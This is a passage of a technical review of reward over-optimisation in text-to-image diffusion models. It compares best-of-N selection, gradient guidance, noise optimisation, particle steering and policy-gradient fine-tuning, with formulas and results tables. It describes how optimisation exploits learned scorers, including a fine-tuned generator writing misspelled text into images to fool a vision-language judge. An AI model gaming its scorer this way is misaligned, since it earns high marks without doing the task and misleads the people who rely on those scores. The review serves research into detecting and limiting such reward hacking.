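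Local search also loosens the guarantee that best-of-N provides. Bhatnagar tried a version with four rounds of four images, in which each new round varies the noise of the best image so far. The first round can make an image up to 4 times as likely. Each later round can multiply this by 5, because it chooses among the previous best image and four variations of it. The limit after four rounds is therefore 500 times, compared with 16 for best-of-16. The search was correct for 60.6% of prompts and best-of-16 for 58.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) suggests that images found by search could serve as adversarial examples against the scorer, and proposes training more robust scorers on them.

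### Hundreds and thousands of samples

Only a few image experiments go far beyond 100 samples, and their results depend heavily on which scorer picks the image. Kim and colleagues tried N = 16, 64 and 256 on Stable Diffusion 2.1. When BLIP-2 picked, the chosen images got worse as N grew. Some images chosen by CLIP or ImageReward looked less realistic or showed only part of an object. BLIP-2 was the weakest of their scorers on counting prompts, where it ranked a matching image above a mismatched one only 56.5% of the time.

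Better pickers can choose among more samples before accuracy starts to fall. On the 156 prompts that were hard for at least one of Bhatnagar's models, accuracy with the VLM picker rose until about N = 120 and then stayed flat. It fell only on the prompts with unfamiliar objects, where it peaked at N = 20 and was 0.6 points lower at N = 32. Bhatnagar also cites SANA 1.5, another generator, whose GenEval score rose from 0.81 to 0.96 when a VLM picked the best of 2,048 samples. A detector produces that score, so the gain is unlikely to come mainly from images with mistakes that only VLMs overlook.

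*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) tested several fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with N up to 128. On GenEval2, the base model's score rose from 0.180 for one image to 0.685 for the best of 128. The official Flow-GRPO checkpoint rose from 0.235 to 0.666, and the base model overtook it between N = 16 and N = 32.

Their explanation uses quantiles. Let ΔQ(u) be the amount by which fine-tuning raises the score at quantile u, where u = 0.5 is the median image and u close to 1 is among the best. The advantage of fine-tuning under best-of-N is then

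A_N = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) N u^(N−1) du

With N = 1, all quantiles of the score distribution count equally. As N grows, almost all the weight moves to the top quantiles, so a fine-tuned model that improves typical images but lowers the best ones eventually scores below the base model. On text rendering and a preference score, the fine-tuned models stayed ahead at every N tested.

But Wang and Ying picked samples using the same score they used for evaluation, and on GenEval2 that score comes from a VLM. Every mistake the VLM misses therefore counts as a success, and the score cannot fall as N grows. Bhatnagar gave both models the same number of tries, judged success by the VLM and the detector together, and found the fine-tuned model still 14 points ahead on the hard prompts at 128 tries. The disagreement could come from the different prompts or from Wang and Ying's score, which gives partial credit.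 Missed mistakes could also contribute, since a model that draws more wrong images has more chances to draw one that the VLM overrates.

### What selection implies for the three views

Bhatnagar's study judges images by whether they match their prompts, so a garish or distorted picture counts as correct if the objects, counts, colours and positions are right. The chosen images had about the same LAION score as random base images, 5.4, but they weren't chosen for looks, so this doesn't show what selecting purely for looks would do with thousands of samples. The closest evidence is Ma and colleagues' experiment with about 96 samples.

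If damage depends on how far a method moves the distribution, that would explain why best-of-N does so little. Best-of-16 moves it by at most 1.84 nats, and best-of-2,048 by at most 6.6. But distance can't explain why the results of PickScore and the VLM picker differ by 12 points, because both chose from the same sets of 16 images and so, apart from ties, moved the distribution equally far.

The gradient view and the distance view both predict that best-of-N should avoid adversarial images. There are no reports from these experiments of images like the noise or uniform textures seen in some training runs, which is consistent with both views and so does not favour either. The overlooked mistakes show that a picker's errors can accumulate even when its gradient is not used. None of the experiments compares best-of-N with gradient-based methods at equal KL, so they cannot show whether using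 a gradient makes exploitation worse at the same distance.

The results fit the scorer view best, since changing the picker changed the outcome so much, but the scorer does not explain everything. On position prompts, even a perfect picker failed because the base model produced too few correct images. On the 258 prompts with familiar objects, best-of-16 with the GenEval reward as picker gave a correct image for 43.2%, while a single image from the model fine-tuned on that reward was correct for 54.6%. The detector judge's bias towards fine-tuned images may account for some of the gap. Still, both methods used the same scorer, and the one that optimised harder against it produced more correct images rather than more exploitation.

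## Whether steering each sample avoids exploitation

Like best-of-N, reward guidance and noise optimisation leave the generator's weights unchanged, but they use the scorer's gradient to change an image while the sampler is producing it. A bad result therefore affects only that image. However, unlike best-of-N, these methods can produce images that the base model would almost never generate.

### Adding the gradient to each denoising step

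The oldest of these methods is classifier guidance, from 2021. It takes the Gaussian from which a random sampler draws xₜ₋₁, with centre μ(xₜ) and spread σₜ, and moves the centre in the direction that raises a score r:

xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ) + λₜ ∇r(xₜ) + σₜε

Here ε is fresh noise, ∇ is the gradient with respect to xₜ, and λₜ is the guidance strength. Originally, r came from a classifier and measured how likely the image was to belong to the requested class. Black and colleagues point out that an ordinary scorer would first need retraining on noisy images, because xₜ is noisy.

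Universal guidance, from 2023, avoids the retraining by scoring the one-step clean prediction x̂₀. At each step the network predicts x̂₀ from xₜ, the scorer rates the prediction, and backpropagation through both networks gives the gradient with respect to xₜ. The rule becomes

xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ) + λₜ ∇r(x̂₀(xₜ)) + σₜε

According to *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026), universal guidance extends the rule by also optimising the clean prediction directly and by repeating each step. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a simpler method, uses the rule unchanged.

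*NoiseTilt* (Hwang, Min et al., 2026) explains why strong guidance damages images. In units of σₜ, guidance adds (λₜ/σₜ)∇r to the random noise ε at each step, but the network learned to continue from states disturbed by ε alone. For a latent of 16,384 numbers, ε has a length of about 128 and almost never differs from that by more than 3. If guidance shifts every number by 0.1σₜ, the typical length of the total disturbance rises only to 128.6, which is within the normal range. A shift of 0.5σₜ raises it to 143, which ordinary noise practically never reaches.

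The weaker of these two shifts gives a KL divergence of 82 nats from an unguided step, and the stronger gives 2,048. Doubling the strength quadruples the divergence, and each further guided step adds more. These sums are only upper bounds, but they show how quickly a sampler can exceed the 1.84 nats of best-of-16.

### Why early gradients mislead

The weak point of universal guidance is x̂₀, which early in sampling is a blurry average of many possible images. The score of an average can differ greatly from the average of the scores. Suppose one number in the finished image will be either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and the scorer returns its square. Both outcomes score 1, so correct guidance would do nothing. But an early prediction might be 0.1, which scores 0.01, and the gradient pushes it away from zero. In an image, such a push could favour sharp detail before the picture's content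 is determined.

One remedy is to average the gradient over many guesses at the clean image, as loss-guided diffusion does. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the LAION predictor. With 100 guesses per step, the score fell from 5.37 to 5.22. They conclude that estimating the gradient of a complex scorer well requires completing the image.

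### Was weak guidance safe only because it was weak?

In 2023, Black and colleagues compared universal guidance with their policy-gradient method, DDPO, on the single prompt "wolf". Averaged over 50 images, the LAION score was 5.95 for the base model, 6.14 with universal guidance, and 6.63 with DDPO after 20,000 reward queries. Guidance took almost two minutes per image, while the model fine-tuned with DDPO took four seconds.

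Guidance achieved just over a quarter of DDPO's gain. Black and colleagues used the settings recommended for style transfer, so stronger guidance might well have achieved more. They didn't check either method with a held-out scorer in this comparison, so we can't tell whether either gain was real. Guidance this weak was also unlikely to do much damage.

Jeon and Kim's comparison from November 2026 includes much stronger methods. One is FreeDoM, which repeats guided steps at some noise levels. Another is NoiseTilt, the method of Hwang and colleagues, which leaves the centre of each step alone and replaces the random noise with

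√ρ w + √(1 − ρ) ε

where w is the scorer's gradient after a "whitening" operation that makes it resemble ordinary noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. The random part shrinks as the guided part grows, so the total length stays near 128. Hwang and colleagues report that NoiseTilt reached a higher aesthetic score with 25 network evaluations than the best competing method with 500.

RadAG, Jeon and Kim's own method, changes where the gradient enters. In a transformer, attention logits determine how much each part of the image draws on every other part. RadAG computes the scorer's gradient at the logits of one late block and moves those logits in the direction that lowers the score. The rest of the network then gives a deliberately worse prediction, v_adv, and the sampler moves away from it:

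v_RadAG = v + w(v − v_adv)

Here v is the ordinary velocity and w is now a number that sets the strength. For small changes to the logits, the score of the clean prediction rises by w times the amount that the worse prediction loses. Backpropagation stops at the chosen block, which makes the backward pass through the generator about six times faster than in DPS.

The table gives results for FLUX.2-klein-4B, a generator that needs only four sampling steps, on 5,000 prompts with the LAION predictor as the scorer. The other three scorers, ImageReward and the image-quality measures Q-Align and NIMA, are held out. SEG blurs attention to make its worse prediction and uses no scorer.

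| Method | LAION score (optimised) | ImageReward | Q-Align | NIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.29 | 1.071 | 2.87 | 5.13 |
| SEG | 5.46 | 1.145 | 3.10 | 5.32 |
| DPS | 5.34 | 1.073 | 2.88 | 5.13 |
| FreeDoM | 6.15 | 1.026 | 3.13 | 5.41 |
| NoiseTilt | 6.38 | 1.095 | 3.06 | 5.31 |
| RadAG | 6.52 | 1.107 | 3.11 | 5.33 |

DPS barely changed any of the scores. FreeDoM raised the LAION score twenty times as much and lowered ImageReward, which suggests that DPS was harmless because it was weak. But FreeDoM also has the highest Q-Align and NIMA scores in the table, so its images may be more attractive and slightly less faithful to their prompts. NoiseTilt and RadAG raised the LAION score more than FreeDoM did and lowered no held-out score, so the way the gradient is applied evidently matters as well as its strength.

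Much of RadAG's extra gain over SEG seems to be specific to the LAION predictor. RadAG raised the LAION score by 1.23 and SEG raised it by 0.17, but on the held-out scorers the two are almost level on Q-Align and NIMA, and SEG is ahead on ImageReward. This isn't exploitation as long as RadAG's images are better than the unguided ones.

RadAG is also the fastest of the gradient methods on this generator. With PickScore as the scorer, an image took 1.9 seconds, compared with 2.8 for DPS, 3.3 for NoiseTilt and 0.6 without guidance. On SDXL, RadAG was barely faster than DPS, taking 39 seconds compared with 40. Jeon and Kim also found that RadAG lowered the CLIP score on SDXL, a measure of prompt match, from 26.9 to 26.3. Part of that drop may be because they gave the prompt less weight in the guided runs than in the unguided ones.

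### Optimising the starting noise

Noise optimisation avoids the blurry predictions altogether by scoring the finished image. Let G(z) be the image that the sampler produces from noise z. Each update runs the whole sampler, scores the result, backpropagates through every step and changes the noise:

z ← z + ℓ ∇r(G(z))

where the gradient is now with respect to z and ℓ is the step size. DOODL (2023) was an early version. Tang and colleagues describe it as optimising noise recovered from existing images, with the aim of raising their CLIP and aesthetic scores. Their own method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), uses a random sampler and optimises the fresh noise added at every step as well as the starting noise. A 50-step run then has about 50 times as many numbers to adjust, and the score rises faster.

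Using more sampling steps can weaken or strengthen optimisation, depending on whether the time or the number of updates is fixed. When Tang and colleagues allowed one minute per image, 20 steps gave a LAION score of 6.77 and 50 steps only 5.75, because shorter sampling runs leave time for more updates. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the number of updates at 50, and the score rose with the number of steps. They call this a hallmark of reward hacking, but it could equally reflect the additional noise vectors, which would also make genuine improvement easier.

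DNO is a far stronger optimiser than best-of-N. It reached a LAION score of 8.59 in five minutes per image, while best-of-N reached 6.53 in ten. It can also match fine-tuned models. By Tang and colleagues' estimates, DDPO needed 56 hours of training on one GPU to reach 7.18, while DNO reaches 7.20 in three minutes per image. Fine-tuning with DDPO therefore takes less time overall only after about 1,100 images. AlignProp reached 8.94 after 12 hours of training, so it takes less time than five minutes of DNO per image after about 145 images.

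But the images can leave the base model's range. When Tang and colleagues optimised for brightness with the prompt "black duck", the duck turned white after 50 updates. They attribute such failures to the noise. For instance, a vector of zeros has the highest density under a standard normal distribution, but a sampler almost never draws a vector that short. The network has never learned to denoise from such a vector, so it may make large errors.

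Their remedy penalises noise that doesn't look like a normal draw. It cuts z into m short pieces of k numbers each (k = 2 by default) and averages the pieces. For real noise the average should be close to zero, and the probability that its length exceeds M is at most

p₁ = min{1, 2 exp(−mM²/2k)}

With 16,384 numbers there are 8,192 pairs, so an average of length 0.1 has a probability below 3 in a billion. A second bound, p₂, checks whether the pieces have the right spread and are uncorrelated. Since shuffling normal noise leaves it equally likely, the method repeats both tests on random reorderings of z, which exposes patterns that one ordering might hide. It then maximises

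r(G(z)) + γ × average over reorderings of (ln p₁ + ln p₂)

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. At the same brightness, the penalised images kept closer to their prompts. When the LAION score was the target, the penalty hardly slowed its rise and kept HPSv2 and PickScore from falling.

By design, the penalty tests whether the noise looks normal. Normal-looking noise ensures that the base model could have drawn an image, but doesn't show how likely it was to do so. If the base model draws some exploit once in a million images, the noise that leads to it looks as normal as any other and passes both tests. NoiseTilt has the same limitation. With ρ = 0.01, every disturbance has an ordinary length, but the KL divergence of the step is again 82 nats.

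*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) attributes exploitation to the space in which these methods search. Pixels and latents have so many unstructured dimensions that an optimiser can raise the score with meaningless noise patterns, so the paper optimises the embedding of the empty prompt instead. That may explain strange textures, but it doesn't explain a black duck turning white, which is a meaningful change.

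### Penalising drift in the images

Zhai and colleagues ran DNO with its noise penalty and still saw severe exploitation. For the prompt "generate an image of a fly", it produced an image with a high LAION score and no fly. They argue that a method has to control the images directly, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Their proof uses a linear sampler in which each step multiplies the image by θ, and shows that the KL divergence for a given change in noise grows without limit as θ grows. Keeping the noise close to its starting point therefore doesn't guarantee that the images stay close too. This isn't quite an objection to DNO's penalty, which never required the noise to stay close.

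MIRA, their method, subtracts from the score a penalty for the KL divergence between the images that the optimised noise z produces and those that the original noise z₀ produces. Since nobody can compute that divergence exactly, MIRA uses

β(S₀ − S), with S = Σₜ σₜ² ‖s(xₜ)‖²

where s is the network's estimate of the gradient of the log density at xₜ, and S₀ is the same sum for z₀. This is a loose substitute. It compares only the lengths of the two sets of gradients, so two very different images can have a penalty of zero. The algorithm also computes S₀ once and then holds it fixed, so in practice the penalty just rewards a large S.

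The results on 45 animal prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the LAION predictor were as follows. CLIPScore measures prompt match, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the method's image to the base model's:

| Method | Minutes per image | LAION score | CLIPScore | Preferred to base image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.04 | 5.37 | – | – |
| Best of 50 | 1.64 | 6.11 | 24.07 | 56% |
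| DNO | 5 | 9.04 | 22.96 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5 | 5.65 | 25.96 | 60% |

Another of Zhai and colleagues' tables gives 6.04 for best-of-50. DNO raised the LAION score by 3.68, but GPT-4o judged its images no better than the base model's, which is exploitation by the usual definition. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80% of the time. MIRA's images also stayed closer to the base model's, at a distance of 0.063 compared with 0.281 for DNO, as measured by CMMD, which compares sets of images and which MIRA doesn't optimise.

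The scorer and the gradient are the same in both methods, so they can't explain the difference. That favours the distance view, but MIRA also achieved only 8% of DNO's gain. Stopping DNO after about a minute might have produced a similar score and similar images, but Zhai and colleagues don't compare the methods at equal scores. GPT-4o was also instructed to avoid vivid colours and unnatural lighting, which would count against any strongly optimised image.

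Tests with two cruder scorers, darkness and brightness, provide better evidence for MIRA. For darkness, MIRA kept 84% of DNO's gain, and GPT-4o preferred its images to the base model's 89% of the time, compared with 67% for DNO's. For brightness, it kept 87% of the gain, and the preference rates were 91% and 76%. In these tests, the penalty seems to do more than weaken the optimiser. The advantage was sometimes small with more realistic targets. On SDXL, with HPSv2 as the scorer, people preferred MIRA to DNO only 56% of the time.

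Noise optimisation can also exploit a scorer whose gradient is unavailable. Zhai and colleagues tested DNO with file size as the target, and its images became nearly blank. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so DNO estimates one from the scores of slightly altered images, though it still backpropagates through the generator.

### Reweighting and resampling partial images

Particle methods run several denoising processes in parallel and shift computation towards the promising ones. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Feynman-Kac steering. It starts k images, or particles, from different noise. At chosen steps, it scores the clean image predicted from each particle, uses the scores to weight the particles, and draws k new particles from the old ones with probabilities proportional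 to the weights. High-scoring particles tend to be copied and low-scoring ones tend to be dropped before denoising continues.

Each particle's weights must multiply to exp(λr(x₀)) over the whole run, where λ sets the strength of the steering. One choice is to weight each particle by the exponential of λ times the rise in its score since the last resampling. With enough particles, the finished images then follow the exponentially reweighted distribution. For example, if λ = 1 and the scores of four particles have risen by 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first particle has a weight of 2.72 and the others have a weight of 1 each. Resampling then produces an average of 1.9 copies of the first particle and 0.7 of each of the others.

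This method uses no gradient, and every denoising step is one that the base model could have taken. It protects less than best-of-N, however, because the limit on how much more likely an image can become multiplies with each round, as it does in local search. Four rounds with four particles could make an image 256 times as likely. Choosing only the best particle at every step, as the related method SVDD does, also reduces variety, because every survivor is a copy of the same particle.

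The gains from steering appear real at small budgets. Singhal and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.8 billion parameters) with ImageReward and checked the results with GenEval, which they did not use for steering. With three particles, the steered model scored higher on GenEval than a fine-tuned SDXL (2.6 billion parameters) and used less compute.

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, combine particles with guidance in a method called DAS. Each particle takes a guided step, and its weight then corrects for the guidance:

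new weight = old weight × [p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) / τ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)] × exp(rise in score)

where p is the probability density of the step under the base model and τ its density under guidance. If the gradient predicts the rise in score exactly, the last two factors cancel, apart from a constant. If it predicts a rise of 2 and the score rises by only 1, the particle loses about 63% of its weight relative to one that rose as predicted. DAS also multiplies the score by a factor that starts at zero and grows to its full value during sampling. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) gives the reason, which is that estimates of the final score are inaccurate while the images are still noisy. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) treats this gradual increase as what distinguishes DAS from earlier guided particle methods.

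*Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) states that the weighted images in DAS converge to the reweighted distribution as the number of particles grows without limit, though in practice people use only a handful of particles. This guarantee covers only sampling errors. If the scorer overrates a common flaw, the reweighted distribution contains more of that flaw, and even a perfect sampler reproduces it. Kim, Kim and Park count low diversity as a sign of over-optimisation. DAS has an advantage over training without a penalty in this respect, because its target keeps some of the base model's variety at any finite optimisation strength.

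Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA with these methods at equal computing time per image, again on 45 prompts with GPT-4o as the judge. With the LAION predictor as the scorer, GPT-4o preferred DAS with 8 particles to MIRA 62% of the time. It preferred MIRA to Feynman-Kac steering with 16 particles 58% of the time and to best-of-50 53%. With so few prompts, all three results could be due to chance. With brightness or darkness as the scorer, GPT-4o preferred MIRA to each of the three methods at least 73% of the time. The base model probably rarely produces very bright or very dark images, so methods that mostly select among its samples need many more samples to find one.

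## Whether policy gradients find the same exploits more slowly

Unlike guidance and noise optimisation, fine-tuning changes every image the generator will produce. It can use the scorer's gradient (direct backpropagation) or not (policy gradients). Yinan Zhang and colleagues suspected that access to this gradient makes reward hacking more likely, and they concluded that their policy-gradient method was more robust.

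Backpropagation might exploit a scorer sooner than policy gradients do, reaching bad images after fewer reward queries or less computing time. It might also exploit the scorer more severely, producing worse images at the same score or at the same distance from the base model. It does optimise faster on small sets of prompts, where DRaFT raised the LAION score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. If speed were the only difference, policy gradients would reach the same exploits with enough training.

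### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues, treats each denoising step as a decision. Given a prompt, a step number t and a noisy image xₜ, the generator draws a slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁ from the Gaussian distribution that a random sampler uses. Only the finished image x₀ gets a score, so a run of 50 decisions gets a single number.

Training should raise the mean score J, which is the sum over all possible runs of each run's probability times its score. When the weights change, the probabilities of the runs change, but the score of a given image does not. Since the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of ln p, the gradient of the mean score is

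∇J = mean over runs of r(x₀) Σₜ ∇ ln p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)

This is the REINFORCE estimator, which dates from 1992. It uses the score r(x₀) only as a multiplier and never differentiates it, so the score can come from a file size, a pass/fail verdict or a written judgement as well as from a neural network.

For a Gaussian step with centre μ and spread σₜ,

∇ ln p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) = (xₜ₋₁ − μ)/σₜ² × ∂μ/∂θ

where θ stands for the weights and xₜ₋₁ − μ is the noise that the sampler happened to add. The update moves the centre towards that noise if the run scored well, and away from it if the run scored badly. To decide what counts as scoring well, Black and colleagues subtract the average score for the same prompt and divide by its standard deviation.

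Backpropagating through every step of the same random sampler gives an estimate of the same ∇J. Averaged over enough images, the two methods would change the weights in the same way, which is a good theoretical reason to expect the same exploits from both. (Truncated versions such as DRaFT-1 follow a different direction, so the argument doesn't cover them.)

Policy gradients need more images than backpropagation to find the direction. In the earlier linear example, with 16,384 numbers and the score w·x, backpropagation obtains w exactly from one image. A REINFORCE estimate from one image has a root-mean-square length of 128, while the average it estimates has a length of 1. Averaging over 256 images, the number DDPO draws in each round, reduces the noise to a length of 8, still eight times the length of the signal.

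The noise also differs between features. Suppose again that fine texture varies a tenth as much as coarse layout. The estimate of how the score depends on texture is then ten times as noisy as the estimate for layout, and policy gradients need 100 times as many images to make it equally precise. They should therefore find exploits in layout or background long before exploits in texture, whereas backpropagation detects both at once. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because real training changes weights that all the images share. But they suggest that policy gradients delay some exploits much more than others and don't rule any out.

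DDPO also has a version that uses each batch of images for several updates. After the first update the images no longer come from the current generator, so the method weights each step by the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one. With A for the normalised score, it maximises

min{ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A}

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. If A is positive, raising ρ above 1 + ε brings no further gain. Black and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, which is very small by the standards of reinforcement learning. The limit starts afresh with every batch, so it restrains how fast the generator changes but not how far it eventually goes.

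DPOK, which another group developed at the same time, also uses policy gradients but penalises the generator for KL divergence from the base model. Black and colleagues report that DPOK optimises only ImageReward and mostly trains a separate generator for each prompt, whereas they trained a single generator on up to 398 prompts.

### Randomness and groups in Flow-GRPO

A flow model usually samples deterministically, which leaves policy-gradient training with no choices to reinforce. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adds randomness during training. With the earlier convention, in which t runs from 1 down to 0 and v is the network's velocity, a step of size Δ becomes

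xₜ₋Δ = xₜ − Δ[v + (σ²/2t) ε̂] + σ√Δ z

Here z is fresh noise, σ sets its amount, and ε̂ = xₜ + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise already in the image. The extra term in the brackets removes some of the old noise to compensate for the new. If the network is accurate and the steps are small, the finished images follow the same distribution as before.

That guarantee holds for the base model but may fail once training has changed the weights, as Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*. This matters because people usually train with a random sampler but generate images with a deterministic one.

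For each prompt, Flow-GRPO draws a group of images and compares them only with each other. Image i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

which then takes the place of A in the clipped objective at every denoising step. If one of four images passes a detector's check, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four pass or all four fail, the group teaches the generator nothing.

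Dividing by the standard deviation gives four images that score 0.301, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.300 the same advantages as four that score 1, 0, 0 and 0. Once all the images for a prompt are about equally good, training therefore reinforces small differences in score as strongly as it did large ones, even if the small differences are meaningless. DDPO's normalisation has much the same effect. Policy gradients can thus amplify small errors in a scorer without using its gradient.

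Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO raised the share of GenEval checks passed from 63% to 95%, and text-rendering accuracy from 59% to 92%. To save time, it uses fewer denoising steps in training than in normal use.

Some later policy-gradient methods share features with direct backpropagation. DenseGRPO scores predictions of the clean image partway through sampling, similarly to ReFL, and rewards each step for the improvement it brings. Euphonium, a policy-gradient method for video, adds the gradient of a learned scorer to the sampling steps during training.

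### What DDPO exploited, and how soon

Black and colleagues report two exploits for DDPO, both involving scorers without a usable gradient. Rewarding large JPEG files led to images of pure noise. With the VLM LLaVA checking the number of animals, the trained model produced eight turtles with "sixx ttutttas" written above them.

The writing above the turtles is a typographic attack, in which a model that can read relies on the writing in an image rather than the rest of the image. Researchers had known of this weakness in CLIP since 2021, but DDPO found it in LLaVA using only scores.

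Policy gradients can therefore exploit scorers that direct backpropagation cannot train on. Where both methods apply, they have sometimes produced similar results, such as the high-frequency texture that Clark and colleagues got by rewarding incompressible images.

DDPO also produced a milder change that may be an exploit. When Black and colleagues used LLaVA to reward pictures of animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, nearly all the images came to look like cartoons. They suggest that such scenes may mostly have been cartoons in the base model's training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation attributes the change to the scorer.

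To see how soon over-optimisation starts, they trained one model on ImageReward with four prompts and tracked the LAION score as a check. Within 25,000 reward queries, the LAION score had dropped for one prompt, "four wolves in the park". They considered this neither severe nor unreasonably fast, and the images still looked good after 20,000 queries. However, this check is weak because the LAION predictor scores how attractive an image is, so it would not penalise an attractive picture with only three wolves.

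DDPO took 50,000 queries to reach its corrected LAION score of 7.4, but the generator can lose variety well before that. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) used DDPO on a model that generates only faces. The average LAION score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, and the faces came to look alike, clustering around the original model's highest-scoring face.

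They traced the collapse to the early, noisy steps. When they began sampling with the fine-tuned model and then switched to the base model, they found that the early steps influenced the finished image most. To reduce the collapse, they trained on later steps, starting from partly noised images, which kept more variety without lowering the average score. If early steps drive collapse under DDPO, DRaFT-1 must collapse in some other way, because its gradient comes only from the last step.

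A method that learns from its own samples can also fail to learn what it never generates. The base model never managed "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black and colleagues improved results on that prompt only by training on other prompts at the same time. *DiffExp* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trained with DDPO on that prompt alone, using ImageReward. The generator failed to find images with a bicycle and changed the style of the pictures without matching the prompt any better. This limitation should also delay exploits that the base model almost never produces, unless small steps towards them already raise the score.

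### Human ratings of the two families

In the largest of these comparisons, Yinan Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts written by real users. Their policy-gradient method resembles DDPO, but it also keeps training the model on ordinary captioned images. They compared it with ReFL, DRaFT-LV and reward-weighted training, which retrains the model on images from the base model and gives more weight to high-scoring ones. They also tried a fourth method, RAFT, but it became unstable.

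Five people judged each pair of images on 400 prompts. They preferred the policy-gradient model to the base model 80.3% of the time, and also to each of its rivals. The scores are for test prompts from the same source as the training prompts:

| Method | ImageReward (optimised) | LAION score | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Policy gradients | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
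| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL has by far the highest ImageReward score but ranks next to last, and its images are overly detailed and full of high-frequency noise, so it is clearly exploiting the scorer. But ReFL also optimised much harder than the policy-gradient model did, so the result doesn't show which model's images would look better at the same score.

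The comparison with DRaFT-LV is more informative because the two methods' ImageReward scores are nearly equal. Relative to the base model, the LAION score rose by 0.135 under policy gradients and fell by 0.138 under DRaFT-LV, and people preferred the policy-gradient images. At first sight, this is good evidence that backpropagation leads to worse reward hacking as well as earlier reward hacking.

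Several other differences between the two runs weaken this evidence. DRaFT-LV was the only method that trained LoRA matrices instead of the full weights. Its learning rate was 25 times as high, and its batches were less than a fifth as large.

It was also the only method in the table that never trained on captioned images. Those images came from a collection that Yinan Zhang and colleagues had filtered to keep only pictures the LAION predictor rated 6 or higher. The policy-gradient model had therefore trained on images that the supposedly independent scorer rates highly, which could account for its higher LAION score.

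Captioned images also affect exploitation. When Yinan Zhang and colleagues removed them from their method, its pictures became grainy and less realistic after the same number of steps, so policy gradients alone evidently did not prevent reward hacking. A fair test would have given DRaFT-LV the same captioned images or withheld them from both methods.

Even with those images, the people that the policy-gradient model generated became less varied in skin tone, which ImageReward doesn't measure. The model's score for how far four skin-tone categories depart from equal shares, where lower is better, rose from 0.567 to 0.659. A second model, trained on ImageReward, object detection and skin-tone variety together, scored 0.499. Yinan Zhang and colleagues rewarded variety by scoring 16 images for the same prompt as a set, because a scorer that rates one image at a time can't measure variety across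 images.

The 200-fold difference in speed found with 45 animal names also nearly disappeared in these experiments, which used 1.5 million prompts. The policy-gradient method converged in about 1,000 steps of 2,048 images each, or about 2 million images, and took 12.1 hours of computing time. DRaFT-LV took about 4,000 steps of 384 images, or 1.5 million images, and 8.4 hours. Yinan Zhang and colleagues may not have found good settings for DRaFT-LV, or policy gradients may gain more from very large batches.

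The human ratings also conflict with earlier ones, in which Prabhudesai and colleagues' raters preferred AlignProp to DDPO. DDPO had barely raised the score in that earlier experiment, whereas policy gradients and DRaFT-LV had raised it about equally in this one. Neither result settles how policy gradients and direct backpropagation compare when both have trained well.

### Comparisons at the same score

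Plotting a held-out score against the optimised score, instead of against training time, shows whether one method exploits the scorer more than another. Ziyi Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO, AlignProp and their own method. The targets were the LAION predictor, PickScore and HPSv2, and each run had another scorer as a check. They describe reinforcement learning as less susceptible to over-optimisation than backpropagation, but less sample-efficient.

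At a LAION score of about 7, AlignProp drew every animal in one painting style. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". Both had lost variety, though putting a shark on grass is arguably a more serious mistake than repeating a painting style. The two methods exploited the same scorer in different ways. This fits the expectation that policy gradients find exploits in layout and background first, although one set of pictures is weak evidence.

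Ziyi Zhang and colleagues also ran DDPO in two versions, with 2 and with 100 updates per round of 256 images. The version with 100 updates learned faster but over-optimised more at the same score. Neither version used the scorer's gradient, so access to the gradient can't explain the difference. The number of updates is a likelier cause than the learning rate, which was lower in the version with 100 updates (0.0001 instead of 0.0003).

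Their own explanation has two parts. The first is that existing methods score only the finished image, not the steps in between. Their method, TDPO, trains a small network, called a critic, to predict the final score from the partly denoised image xₜ, and rewards each step with the actual score minus the prediction.

The prediction depends only on the image before the step, so subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. TDPO therefore optimises the same objective as DDPO on average, and any protection against exploitation must come from steadier learning or some other detail of training.

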